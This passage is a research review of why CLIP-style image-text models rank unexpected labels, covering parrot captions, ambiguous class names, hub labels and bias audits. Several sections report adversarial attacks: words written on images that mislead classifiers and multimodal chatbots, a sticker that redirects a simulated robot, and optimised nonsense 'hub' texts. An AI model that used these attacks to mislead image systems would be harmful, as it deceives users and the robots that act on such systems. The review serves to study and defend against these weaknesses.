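Lin, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* that these models' unintended ability to read comes from captions that repeat words visible in the image, which they call parrot captions. For example, a photograph of a book cover often has the book's title as its caption. During training, the model can then pick the right caption by matching it to the printed title, without learning anything about what books look like.

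To find out how common these captions are, Lin and colleagues ran a text-recognition program over the nearly two billion images of LAION-2B. It found writing in 54.6% of them. About 61% of the images with writing shared at least one word with their caption. (This share is given as above 90% in the paper's introduction, but the counts in its table give 61%.) About 15% of all caption words in the collection also appeared in the image, or 30% counting near-matches in spelling.

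The team then tested whether the writing affects the similarity between image and caption. They erased text from the images by filling the area in from its surroundings, and measured the similarity again with OpenAI's ViT-B-32. Filling in any area loses some information, so as a control they also filled in areas shaped like the text in other images.

| Version of the images with text | Mean similarity to the caption |
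|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.3358 |
| All text erased | 0.2974 |
| Control for erasing all text | 0.3260 |
| Only words shared with the caption erased | 0.2993 |
| Control for erasing shared words | 0.3341 |

Erasing the shared words lowered the similarity by 0.035 more than the control did. In zero-shot classification with a scale of 100, lowering one label's similarity by that much would make that label about 32 times less probable relative to a label whose similarity stayed the same. Some images matched their captions better after the text was erased, as one would expect when the text, such as a watermark or a name on a bag, is unrelated to the caption.

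The average probably exaggerates the effect for ordinary web images. LAION-2B contains only pairs that scored at least 0.28 with an OpenAI CLIP model, so some images were included because of the text in them. This filtering may also explain why parrot captions are so common in LAION-2B. In CC12M, which was collected without CLIP, the program found only 6% of caption words in the images. The CommonPool results also fit this explanation, since filtering training pairs with a model that reads text favours pairs in which reading helps.

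The measurements so far are correlations, but the retraining experiments come closer to showing a cause. Lin and colleagues trained models from scratch on subsets of LAION-2B that differed in how much text they contained. These are the zero-shot ImageNet accuracies for a ViT-B trained on three million pairs each time.

| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 13.1% |
| Images without text | 16.2% |
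| Images with text | 5.2% |
| Images with text, no word shared with the caption | 13.2% |
| Images with text, every caption word in the image | 1.3% |

All the accuracies are low because three million pairs is very little data for such a model, but they can still be compared. Images with text didn't lower accuracy as long as the captions didn't repeat that text. When the captions consisted entirely of words in the image, the model learned almost nothing about objects. The pattern was similar with 12 million pairs, where accuracy was 31.4% for a random selection, 37.0% without text and 12.9% with text only.

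The models trained only on images with text were also the best at matching a picture of a single word to that word. Further increasing the share of caption words that also appear in the image did not improve this ability, possibly because captions made up entirely of such words tend to be short.

The team also trained a larger model on about 107 million pairs, after removing all images with detected text. Its mean similarity between pictures of words and the words themselves was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. It reached 52.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model, which had about four times as much training data. So a model can learn to classify objects reasonably well with much less reading, though the experiment doesn't show how the accuracies would compare if the training sets were the same size.

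One result seems to contradict SCAM. On the pictures of single words, the OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B had a mean similarity of 0.368, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP, which Lin and colleagues take as a stronger bias towards text. Yet in SCAM, written words misled the LAION-2B models less than OpenAI's. The pictures of single words have a blank background, while in SCAM the word competes with an object, and a model that responds strongly to text may respond even more strongly to objects. The two similarity figures also aren't directly comparable, because models can differ in their general level of similarity. SCAM is the more relevant test for a question about ranked lists.

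The parrot-caption account is well supported for models trained on LAION-2B. It remains an inference for OpenAI's models, because Lin and colleagues analysed public datasets, not the 400 million image-text pairs OpenAI used. Their work also dates from 2023, and newer training sets may contain more or fewer parrot captions.

### Words that suit the picture

SCAM pairs each object with an unrelated word, but *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* reports that related words are more effective. The study took 30,940 ImageNet images that an OpenCLIP model classified correctly and wrote each of 579 one-word class names on them. The higher a word's measured similarity to the unaltered image, the more often the attack succeeded, for both generally effective and generally weak words.

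In a second experiment, the attacker had 579 images and 579 words and could use each word only once. Giving each image the most similar word still available raised the success rate by 21% over a random assignment. Successful pairs included a dragonfly with "lycaenid" (a kind of butterfly), a baseball with "ballplayer", and a pizza with "sidewinder" (a snake). The last pair has no obvious connection and seems to be a quirk of the model.

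The similarity between an image and a word largely determines the word's rank before anyone writes it on the image. A label that already ranks second needs a smaller increase in score to come first than one near the bottom. For the same reason, images were harder to attack when the model initially gave the correct label a high probability.

This makes the most effective words the hardest to detect from the list. If "lycaenid" ranks first for a dragonfly, followed by other winged insects, the list looks like an ordinary visual mistake. Searching for lists that mix families of labels, like the one for the Chihuahua with "pizza" on it, will therefore tend to miss these words.

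The study also found a "non-negligible" number of errors in which the model chose neither the correct label nor the written word. Random words produced a larger share of these errors than similar words. The study leaves open whether the errors come from the word's meaning or just from the visual clutter of eight overlaid copies.

### Models that generate text

Many chatbots that accept images pass the output of a CLIP-style image encoder to a language model, which writes the answer. They don't rank labels unless asked to. Westerhoff and colleagues tested such chatbots by asking which of two things an image depicts, such as "(a) clock" or "(b) taxi".

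LLaVA 1.6, an open model, comes in several sizes that share one image encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336. The encoder alone scored 33.85% on the handwritten notes. Accuracy was 58.43% with a 7-billion-parameter language model added and 84.85% with a 34-billion-parameter one. The encoder evidently gave the larger language model enough information to name the object in most cases. Among commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 99.31% to 91.13% and GPT-4o from 99.48% to 96.82%. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made little difference.

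These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) provides more recent evidence, although the four models it tested are also from 2025. One experiment took 600 attacked images from SCAM and two other datasets and altered the misleading text in ten ways. Averaged over two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy was 88.9% on the clean images and 57.1% on the attacked ones. Changing the look of the text, for example by blurring or rotating it, raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while changing or removing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%. The 86.6% average doesn't isolate the effect of meaning perfectly because it includes deleting the text altogether, but it also includes replacing the word with a vaguer one or with meaningless characters.

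Researchers still disagree about how much of the weakness comes from the image encoder. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA 1.5 with an encoder that had resisted written words much better on its own. The new version scored 45.48% on the handwritten notes, less than the original's 54.69%. It also did worse on the blank notes, so the combination may have needed more tuning. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead kept each model's own encoder and switched off the parts that carry text. They report substantial gains for several models answering questions about attacked images. So the encoder seems to contribute to the weakness, but using a more resistant encoder doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will resist written words better.

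Related words may be more effective here too. In the *Multi-Image Setting* study, the accuracy of InstructBLIP, an older model of this kind, fell from 62% to 49% with random words and from 63% to 39% with words chosen for their similarity to the image. But the model had only two options to choose from, so its accuracy was not far above chance even before the attack.

### A household robot that picks up the sticker

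In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) examined how a misread word could affect a robot that has to find a named object in a furnished home, pick it up and carry it to a given place. They worked entirely in simulation.

The standard version of this robot recognises objects with a detector that written words don't affect. Iranmanesh and Liu added a CLIP model, which compares a crop of each detected object with the name of the object the robot is looking for. If the highest similarity exceeds 0.28, the system treats that object as the target and records its position on a map. In trial runs, the right objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. The attacker places a sticker with the target's name on a surface along the robot's route, closer to the start than the real object.

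Without any sticker, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 test episodes and failed only at the final placement in another 49. The researchers used just these 59 so that they could attribute new errors to the sticker. With the sticker added, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 episodes (67.8%), taking the sticker in 37 and a knife lying in front of it in the other three. The sticker had no effect in the remaining 19 episodes, which the researchers attributed to poor viewing angles and obstructed views.

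The researchers measured this rate on a robot they had modified to be vulnerable, in episodes chosen because the robot could do the task. They argue that the design resembles real systems that use CLIP to recognise objects, and they report that a separate navigation robot with a CLIP encoder also misclassified objects under this kind of attack. They compared the attacked runs with runs that had no sticker, so a blank sticker in the same place would have been a useful additional control.

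The modified robot compares each object with only one name, using a fixed threshold, so it produces no lower-ranked labels, such as "sticker" or "sign", that could have revealed the attack.

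## Confusions that come from the class names

Odd labels can also rank high for an image without writing. If a class name suggests something other than what the user meant, the model compares the image with the wrong thing, even if its image encoder works well. The label may then rank too low for images it should describe, or too high for images of something else.

### Names with two senses

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al.) gives two examples of ambiguous class names. ImageNet has one "crane" class for the construction machine and another for the bird. The Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset uses "boxer" for the dog breed, but a text encoder given only that word could just as well produce a vector for an athlete.

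This mistake would be hard to spot in the pet dataset, because all the labels are breeds of cat or dog and a photograph of a boxer can't bring up "referee" or "boxing glove". Other breeds would just rank higher than they should, ahead of the correct label. A template such as "a photo of a {label}, a kind of pet" would supply the missing context. Across 36 datasets, Radford and colleagues gained almost 5 percentage points on average from better templates and from averaging over several of them, but how much of that gain came from resolving ambiguous names is unknown.

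The two cranes are a more extreme case. If both classes are named "crane" and use the same templates, they have the same text vector and therefore the same score for every image. They would appear next to each other in the ranked list with identical percentages, and their order would depend on the sorting routine. The user would have to rename one of them, for example to "construction crane", for their scores to differ.

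Vogel, Shvetsova and colleagues (2022), in *VL-Taboo*, tested whether a model does worst on words that are rare in its training data. They used an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs. They counted the captions that contain each ImageNet class name and measured the model's recall, the share of a class's images that it labels correctly. These are some of the extreme cases they list.

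| Class name | Captions containing it | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| nail | 389,000 | 2% |
| ear, spike, capitulum | 260,000 | 0% |
| tub, vat | 195,000 | 0% |
| crane | 103,000 | 0% |
| mountain tent | 91 | 88% |
| jacamar | 87 | 86% |
| black and gold garden spider, Argiope aurantia | 82 | 90% |

The counts include every sense of a word, so many of the captions with "nail" may be about fingernails. A jacamar is a tropical bird, and the word has no other common meaning. Vogel and colleagues attribute the failures to ambiguity, and the successes to distinctive looks or to names that describe the object. The zero for "crane" could also result from the tie between two identical names. These classes come from the two ends of the range, so they can't show how much ambiguity contributes to errors in general, but they show that a common word can be a useless label.

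### Names at the wrong level of detail

Ge, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models*, looked for naming problems by examining images where the correct label was in the model's top five predictions but not first. They tested OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and found 12,605 such images (25.2%), the gap between its top-1 accuracy of 64.2% and its top-5 accuracy of 89.4%. Setting aside images that show more than one ImageNet object, they traced many of these errors to three problems with the class names.

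Some class names omit the broader class. "Tusker" is an ImageNet class for elephants with tusks, but the model classified 96% of tusker images as other elephant classes whose names contain the word "elephant", such as "Asian elephant". Adding that word to the "tusker" label fixed such errors. However, a photograph of an Asian elephant with tusks fits both labels, so part of the error rate comes from how ImageNet divides up its classes.

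Other names are too general. Most of the pictures in the class "balloon" show hot-air balloons, and the model labelled many of them "airship". "Balloon" also covers other kinds, such as party balloons, so its text vector may not lie close to any one kind. The more specific label "hot-air balloon" often gave the right answer.

Uneven naming can also favour one class over another. The model labelled 91% of the images of screws "metal nail", which Ge and colleagues attribute to the word "metal" appearing in only one of the two labels. The *VL-Taboo* test used plain "nail", which failed almost completely. "Metal nail" removes the ambiguity with fingernails, but the model seems to apply it to other small metal objects too. Ge and colleagues corrected the error with narrower names such as "Allen screw". Testing "metal screw" against "metal nail" would have checked their explanation more directly,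 because it changes only the adjective.

Some near misses in their results are not caused by class names. "Missile" is close to the top of their list of problem classes, with the correct label in the top five but not first for 94% of its images. Rewording the names can't separate "missile" from "projectile", because both classes contain photographs of self-propelled missiles. Because of this overlap, Liang and Davis (2025) dropped "projectile" from their own tests in *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts*.

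The 25-point gap is from a 2021 model, and newer models must have a smaller one. Meta's PE-Core-bigG has a top-1 accuracy of 85.4%, so the correct label can be in second to fifth place for at most 14.6% of images.

### Re-ranking with a hierarchy of labels

Ge and colleagues also tried to repair the names automatically with WordNet, a database that arranges English word meanings from general to specific. For example, it places "strawberry" under "berry", "edible fruit" and "produce". Their method needs no training and has four steps.

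1. Find the images with unreliable predictions. The program classifies each image with no template, with the first 40 of OpenAI's templates, with the last 40 and with all 80. It also classifies a mirrored copy. If the top label changes in any of these trials, the image counts as unreliable.
2. For each of the five highest-ranked labels of an unreliable image, look up the broader term above it in WordNet (the parent) and any narrower terms below it (the children).
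3. Score the image against phrases such as "tusker which is a kind of elephant", using the label itself and each of its children in turn.
4. Give each label the highest of these scores and sort the five again.

In symbols, if c is a label, p its parent and c_1 to c_r its children, the new score is

score(c) = max{sim(c, p), sim(c_1, p), …, sim(c_r, p)}

where sim(c, p) is the similarity between the image and the phrase that joins c and p. A label with ten children has eleven chances to reach a high score, while a label without children has one. The formula may therefore favour broad labels, and 350 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes have children.

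Accuracy rose from 21.6% to 38.7% on the unreliable images and from 64.2% to 67.8% over all of ImageNet, a net gain of about 1,800 images. Re-ranking the top five can only correct images whose right label was already among them, so this gain amounts to about one in seven of the 12,605 near misses. The rest may include animals that look alike, photographs with several objects, and names that WordNet could not clarify.

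Much of this gain disappears when the user already averages over templates. The same model reached 68.5% with OpenAI's 80 templates alone and 68.9% with the hierarchy added. On two other versions of ImageNet, one with newly collected photographs and one with sketches, adding the hierarchy to the templates lowered accuracy very slightly. Most of the 80 templates don't clarify what a word means, so part of the original gain probably came from a more stable text vector rather than a clearer name.

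### Compound names matched by their parts

A class name of several words can match an image that contains only some of what the words describe. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (*DiG-IN*, 2023) found several examples by searching for images on which a zero-shot CLIP model trained on LAION-2B disagreed with a ConvNeXt, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. They started with a generated picture of a class and adjusted the image generator's inputs to raise the CLIP model's probability for that class and lower the ConvNeXt's.

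The CLIP model gave the label "waffle iron" to waffles, "steel arch bridge" to stone bridges and "wooden spoon" to a spoon on a wooden table. The ConvNeXt, which never uses the class names, had low confidence in these labels. This suggests that the names caused the confusions, but the two models also differ in training data and architecture, so the comparison is not a perfect control.

The "space bar" example is ambiguous because the generated picture showed the words "space bar" in front of a starry background, so the CLIP model may have responded to the writing. Augustin and colleagues then searched a public image collection for "an image of a bar in space" and found real images that the model also labelled "space bar". If those images don't contain the words, the ideas of a bar and outer space were enough to produce the label. Searches for waffles, arch bridges and spoons on wooden tables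 also turned up real images with the same errors. The team deliberately looked for failures, so the examples don't indicate how common such errors are.

Training does little to prevent these confusions. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes that a model can match captions to images well while treating each caption as an unordered collection of words. A training batch rarely contains both "a wooden spoon on a table" and "a spoon on a wooden table", so the model can usually find the right caption without identifying which object is wooden.

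The text vector may nevertheless contain this information. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) tested linear classifiers trained to recover which attribute belonged to which object in simple computer-generated scenes. Accuracy from the text vectors stayed above 80% however many objects the scene contained. Accuracy from the image vectors fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, still well above chance. The paper argues that the failure arises when the model compares an image with a text. If so, a metal spoon on a wooden table could get a high similarity to "wooden spoon" even if the text vector records that the spoon is made of wood.

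When a model matches a compound label by its separate words, labels related to just one of those words often rank near it. For a plate of waffles, the model might return "waffle iron" followed by foods. "Waffle" can appear in the ranking only if the user included it among the candidate labels.

### Close neighbours and distant labels

Most lower-ranked labels don't come from a confusion over names. Vogel and colleagues looked at the top five labels for pictures from a dataset of 50 kinds of animal. All five were dogs for a collie and sea animals for a dolphin. For a bobcat, the model was extremely confident, and the other labels were mainly similar-looking animals. Labels like these confirm which general group the model has placed the image in, but they give no reason to suspect a naming problem.

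A user needs a measure of distance between labels to separate close neighbours from distant ones systematically. Liang and Davis use one from earlier research. They arrange the labels in a tree, and the distance between two labels is the height of the lowest category that contains both. In one of their examples, "cleaver" belongs to "knife", which belongs to "edge tool", which belongs to "tool". Within that small tree, a cleaver is at distance 1 from a letter opener (both are knives), 2 from a hatchet (both are edge tools) and 3 from a power drill (both are tools).

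From these distances they compute two averages. Mistake severity is the average distance between the top label and the correct label over the wrong predictions only. The other average, HD@1, covers all predictions and counts a correct one as zero, so

HD@1 = mistake severity × error rate

OpenAI's ViT-L/14, at its higher image resolution, had a top-1 accuracy of 76.58% on ImageNet and a severity of 5.46 in a tree of height 13. Multiplying that severity by the error rate of 23.42% gives the reported HD@1 of 1.28.

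Liang and Davis then had a language model describe each class by mentioning its broader categories and comparing it with its neighbours in the tree. Replacing OpenAI's templates with these descriptions raised accuracy to 77.12% and lowered severity to 5.38 and HD@1 to 1.23. These changes are small, and severity alone can mislead. One variant of their method reached a lower severity on ImageNet by making many more mild mistakes, which brought the average down.

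In one comparison, vision transformers trained only on ImageNet's labels made more mistakes of severity 7 or above than CLIP did. If a CLIP-style model's errors are usually close to the correct label, a distant label near the top of its list is unusual enough to be worth examining.

The same distance can be measured within a single ranked list, from the first label to each lower one. This would reveal some naming problems and miss others. A waffle is a food and a waffle iron is an appliance, so they are far apart in the tree, as are the two kinds of crane. But a tusker is close to an Asian elephant, and a screw is close to a nail. Lists containing such close pairs look like ordinary confusion between similar objects, and a user would need results for many images to notice that one label in the pair almost never comes first.

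### Labels that score high for almost any image

Some labels rank high for many images that have nothing to do with them. Researchers call this hubness, and they call a vector close to many unrelated vectors a hub. Ge and colleagues found that the ImageNet label with the highest average similarity to the images was "fig". They suspect that the text encoder associates it with "Fig.", the abbreviation for "figure", which appears in captions of all kinds of illustrations. They couldn't check this because OpenAI's training data is private.

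Hubs can account for a large share of errors. *TowerBridge* (2026) measured them in image search, where the user enters a caption and the model ranks the images. It defined hubs as the 5% of images that appeared most often in the top ten results. Across 21 CLIP models, a median of 28.1% of failed searches returned a hub, and for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 it was 41.2%. These hubs are images, so the percentages don't carry over to class names.

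Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, searched for the text that would make the strongest hub. They first worked out the ideal vector. The average similarity between a text vector t and a set of images is t·μ, where μ is the average of the image vectors after scaling each to length one. Among text vectors of length one, t·μ is largest when t points in the same direction as μ. They then looked for a string of words whose vector pointed close to that direction, replacing one word or word fragment at a time.

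For OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the hub text was nonsense beginning "today color photo". It had a higher similarity than the human-written caption for 78.6% of the test images from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. For a picture of two boys with skateboards, the rescaled similarities were 1.012 for the nonsense and 0.793 for the human caption. If the rescaling used the customary factor of 2.5, the original similarities differ by about 0.088, which at a scale of 100 would make the nonsense more than 6,000 times as probable as the caption. The effect varied between models. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, that model's own hub text had a higher similarity than the human caption for 54.7% of the images.

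The same effect can occur with ordinary class names. Any label whose text vector points towards μ starts with an advantage. A simple correction is to subtract each label's average similarity over a set of unrelated images from its score. The invented figures below are for a photograph of a pear.

| Label | Similarity to this image | Average over unrelated images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| fig | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
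| pear | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| lamp | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

"Fig" ranks first before the subtraction and "pear" afterwards. If v is the photograph's vector, the corrected score is t·v − t·μ, which equals t·(v − μ). Subtracting the averages is therefore equivalent to removing from the photograph's vector whatever it shares with images in general.

The result depends on which images supply the averages. If the "unrelated" collection is full of fruit, the correction will penalise every fruit label. Correcting too much can also create new hubs, as a related adjustment shows. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (Sato, Kiyama and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that moves image vectors and text vectors towards each other. The method subtracts αg from every image vector and adds αg to every text vector, where g is the average image vector minus the average text vector. For a given image, the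 only part of the score change that varies by label is −α(g·t), where t is the label's text vector.

This term has two parts when g is written out in full. The first part, −α(μ·t), subtracts a fraction of the label's average score, much like the simple correction. The second part adds α times the label's similarity to the average text, so it favours labels with unspecific text vectors. In tests on ten datasets, moderate values of α often improved accuracy, while larger values lowered it and concentrated the predictions on fewer labels. At α = 0.5, the size of the term −g·t had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of images that received each label. Sato and colleagues didn't test subtracting the label averages alone, so their results don't show that such a correction fails, but they are a reason to check it on labelled images.

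### Telling a naming error from embedded text

The label "space bar" could come from writing in the picture or from the separate words in the name. If the label still ranks high with all the writing hidden, the model can't have got it from reading. Rewording the label then helps show whether the error comes from the name or from a visual resemblance.

| Likely cause | After hiding the writing | After rewording the label |
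|---|---|---|
| Embedded text | The odd label usually falls | The odd label may fall too |
| Class name | The odd label stays | The ranking changes |
| Visual resemblance | The odd label stays | The ranking changes little |

Rewording a label can't by itself rule out the influence of text in the image. If a mug has "iPod" written on it, changing the label "iPod" to "portable music player" may lower the label's score because the new wording no longer matches the writing. Doing both tests matters more than their order.

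A change after rewording a label is also weak evidence if any rewording would have caused it. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* warns that small changes in wording can alter a prediction even when the meaning stays the same. A user who suspects that "waffle iron" ranks first for a plate of waffles because of the word "waffle" could therefore try both "iron for making waffles", which keeps the word, and "hinged electric cooking appliance", which drops it. If the first label stays high and the second falls, the word is the likely cause. If both fall equally far, the test shows only that the ranking is sensitive to wording.

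## How the candidate labels and the cut-off shape what the ranked list shows

A ranked list can reveal only the associations it has labels for. If a model links pictures of women with childcare, a list of occupations won't show this unless it includes "nanny" or a similar label. Rewording a label can move it up or down the list. Users also decide how far down the list to look, often by ignoring every label below a certain percentage.

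Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) studied the choice of both candidate labels and cut-off in *Evaluating CLIP*. The team, most of them at OpenAI, tested the company's ViT-L/14 on photographs of people, where an offensive label can do harm.

### Twenty-one labels for ten thousand faces

FairFace is a collection of face photographs balanced by race, gender and age. Agarwal and colleagues had the model classify 10,000 of them using 21 labels. Fourteen of the labels combined FairFace's seven race categories with its two genders. Three were related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"), and four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

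The model ranked a non-human label first for 4.9% of the images. It ranked a crime-related label first for 16.5% of male faces and 9.8% of female faces. The rates also differed by race.

| FairFace category | Crime-related label first | Non-human label first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
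| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Black faces received non-human labels far more often than any other group. White faces received crime-related labels most often, but that rate depends on how well the 14 demographic labels fit as well as on any association with crime, because "thief" can rank first only by scoring higher than all of them. The demographic labels may fit White faces poorly. In a separate OpenAI test, zero-shot CLIP got the race right for 58.3% of White faces and 91.3% of all others. *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that CLIP recognised White faces in FairFace less reliably. One possible reason is that captions seldom mention that a person is white.

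Agarwal and colleagues reported only which kind of label came first, so their figures can't confirm this explanation. The average score gap between "criminal" and a neutral label such as "person" would allow a fairer comparison between groups, because it doesn't depend on the demographic labels.

### Adding the label "child"

People under 20 received the harmful labels most often. The 14 demographic labels described everyone as a man or a woman, so Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child" and classified the images again. For some of the age groups, the table gives the share of images where a crime-related or non-human label ranked first.

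| Age | Original 21 labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Adding the label "child" doesn't change the ratios between the other labels' probabilities, so "child" must have become the top label for every image that lost a harmful one. This happened to 30.7% of the images of children aged 3 to 9, or about seven in eight of those that had a harmful top label.

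Suppose a girl's photograph has a similarity of 0.24 with "suspicious person" and 0.23 with "White woman". With a scale of 100 and no other labels, "suspicious person" gets 73% and "White woman" gets 27%. If the user adds "child", with a similarity of 0.26, the new label gets 84%, while "suspicious person" drops to 11% and "White woman" to 4%. "Suspicious person" is still 2.7 times as probable as "White woman".

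Adding "child" improves an application that displays only the top label, but someone who reads the whole list would still find the harmful label above the demographic ones. That ranking doesn't prove a strong association between children and crime, since "suspicious person" may have come first only because "White woman" describes a small girl poorly.

### Other label sets and newer models

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) kept the seven harmful labels but replaced the 14 demographic ones with one harmless label, "human being". They tested 14 OpenCLIP models on 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Dataset, in which everyone has a neutral expression and wears the same grey T-shirt.

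The rates were much higher than on FairFace. A ViT-B-32 trained on LAION-400M ranked "criminal" first for 99.5% of the Black men and 98.1% of the Latino men. The same architecture trained on LAION-2B did so for 79.6% and 51.0%. For the larger ViT-L models, Birhane and colleagues report that the rates instead rose from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. An earlier paper, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), used the same eight labels, included OpenAI's model, and also found that "human being" rarely came first.

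The models and photographs differ from those in the FairFace experiment, so the label set can't account for the whole difference. But people rarely caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", so the phrase is a weak competitor to "criminal". The 99.5% rate therefore doesn't measure how often the model would assign "criminal" with a more natural list.

The order of the groups also changed. A ViT-B-16 trained on LAION-2B ranked "criminal" first for 49.5% of the Black men and 26.9% of the White men, whereas on FairFace, White faces received crime-related labels more often. One would expect this change if the FairFace result came partly from ill-fitting demographic labels, since here everyone had the same harmless alternative label.

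In a more recent test on FairFace, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025, *Data Matters Most*) classified 10,954 portraits with two OpenAI models and four OpenCLIP models. Crime-related labels came first for 3% to 13% of the images, depending on the model, and non-human labels for at most 1%. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the crime-related rate was 13%, close to the one from 2021, but the non-human rate had fallen to 0%. The paper doesn't list all the competing labels, so it's impossible to tell whether a different label set caused the change.

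The team also tried a method that removes race and gender from the labels' text vectors. It reduced some differences between groups, but crime-related labels became more common overall, rising from 8% to 28% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. If the harmless labels were again races and genders, the method would have weakened the labels that compete with "criminal".

The language of the labels also affects the scores. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, translated test labels into ten languages for several multilingual models. One of these, M-CLIP, combines OpenAI's image encoder with a new text encoder, so a photograph has the same image vector in every language and any difference in its scores between languages must come from the labels. The measured bias varied considerably between languages. Some averages in an early version of the paper don't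 match its tables, so the variation is better established than any ranking of languages. The published version also tests SigLIP 2, a newer family of models.

### Lawmakers, nannies and mobsters

Agarwal and colleagues tested different cut-offs on photographs of members of the US Congress, using 300 occupations as the candidate labels. They kept every label above a fixed percentage rather than only the top one. At a cut-off of 4%, the leading labels for both men and women included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

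They argue that the distribution of labels can contain useful signs of bias "regardless of the top label", but also warn that the lower cut-off produced labels of poorer quality. Both can be true. With 300 labels the average is 0.33%, so "nanny" at 0.5% is weak evidence about any one photograph. A label that appears much more often for women than for men across hundreds of photographs is better evidence, because irrelevant labels with no connection to gender should appear about equally often for both. The paper doesn't give frequencies for these four occupations, so the size of the difference is unknown.

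The cut-off can also change which labels look gendered. In a second experiment, the team used all the labels that three commercial image-recognition services had returned for the photographs. CLIP attached "brown hair" and "blonde" more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. When the team lowered the cut-off from 4% to 0.5%, the labels most typical of men shifted towards clothing, such as "suit" and "tie". Agarwal and colleagues suggest this happened because "executive" and "military person", which had not appeared for women at the higher cut-off, now appeared for both genders and no longer distinguished men from women.

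A high cut-off can exaggerate a small difference. If "executive" typically gets 4.2% for images of men and 3.8% for images of women, the label will seem to apply only to men with a 4% cut-off, but equally to both with a 0.5% cut-off. Comparing the average log-odds of "executive" over another label for men and women would avoid this problem.

### Why the same percentage means different things

Softmax divides 100% among all the labels, so the average percentage falls as the list grows.

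| Number of labels | Average percentage | 4% cut-off relative to average | 0.5% cut-off relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.4 times | 0.05 times |
| 300 | 0.33% | 12 times | 1.5 times |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 40 times | 5 times |

A label can pass the 4% cut-off with a score well below average when there are ten labels, but it needs 40 times the average score when there are 1,000.

The number of labels is only part of the reason, because a strong new label takes more from the others than a weak one. Let each label's weight be exp(s·c), its term in the softmax sum, and let R be the total weight of the new labels divided by that of the old ones. An old label with probability p then has the new probability

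p′ = p / (1 + R)

Suppose "congressman" has 60% for a photograph and "nanny" has 1%. The user adds "legislator" and "lawmaker", which have the same similarity to the image as "congressman". Together, the new labels add 1.2 times the original total weight (R = 1.2), so "nanny" falls to 1%/2.2, or about 0.45%. This is below the 0.5% cut-off, so "nanny" no longer appears in the list.

A cut-off based on score gaps doesn't have this weakness. If the user kept every label whose similarity is within, say, 0.05 of the similarity for "congressman", whether "nanny" passes would depend only on those two labels. A fixed cut-off on SigLIP's sigmoid scores also doesn't depend on the rest of the list.

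Even a user who looks only at the top label is applying a cut-off. With two labels, the first one wins if its score minus the second's is above zero, and zero isn't always the best cut-off. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) tested this on 11,299 smartphone photographs. From the eye region alone, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 labelled 98.8% of the men correctly but only 54.9% of the women. Moving the cut-off changed these figures to 82.5% and 87.6%, and raised overall accuracy from 75.6% to 85.3%. The original top labels had made the model look much worse at recognising women from their eyes than it was, because they don't show the size of the difference between the scores. For whole faces, the same adjustment raised accuracy for women only from 93.7% to 96.1%.

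### How longer lists change the top label

A longer list of labels can also push the correct one out of first place. Agarwal and colleagues used celebrities' names as labels for about 8,000 celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset. ViT-L/14 identified the right person 59.2% of the time with 100 names, 43.3% with 1,000 and 42.2% with 2,000. Adding the first 900 names lowered accuracy by nearly 16 percentage points, while adding the next 1,000 lowered it by about one. An added name lowers accuracy only if it scores higher than the right one, so the number of labels is a poor guide to how hard a list is for the model.

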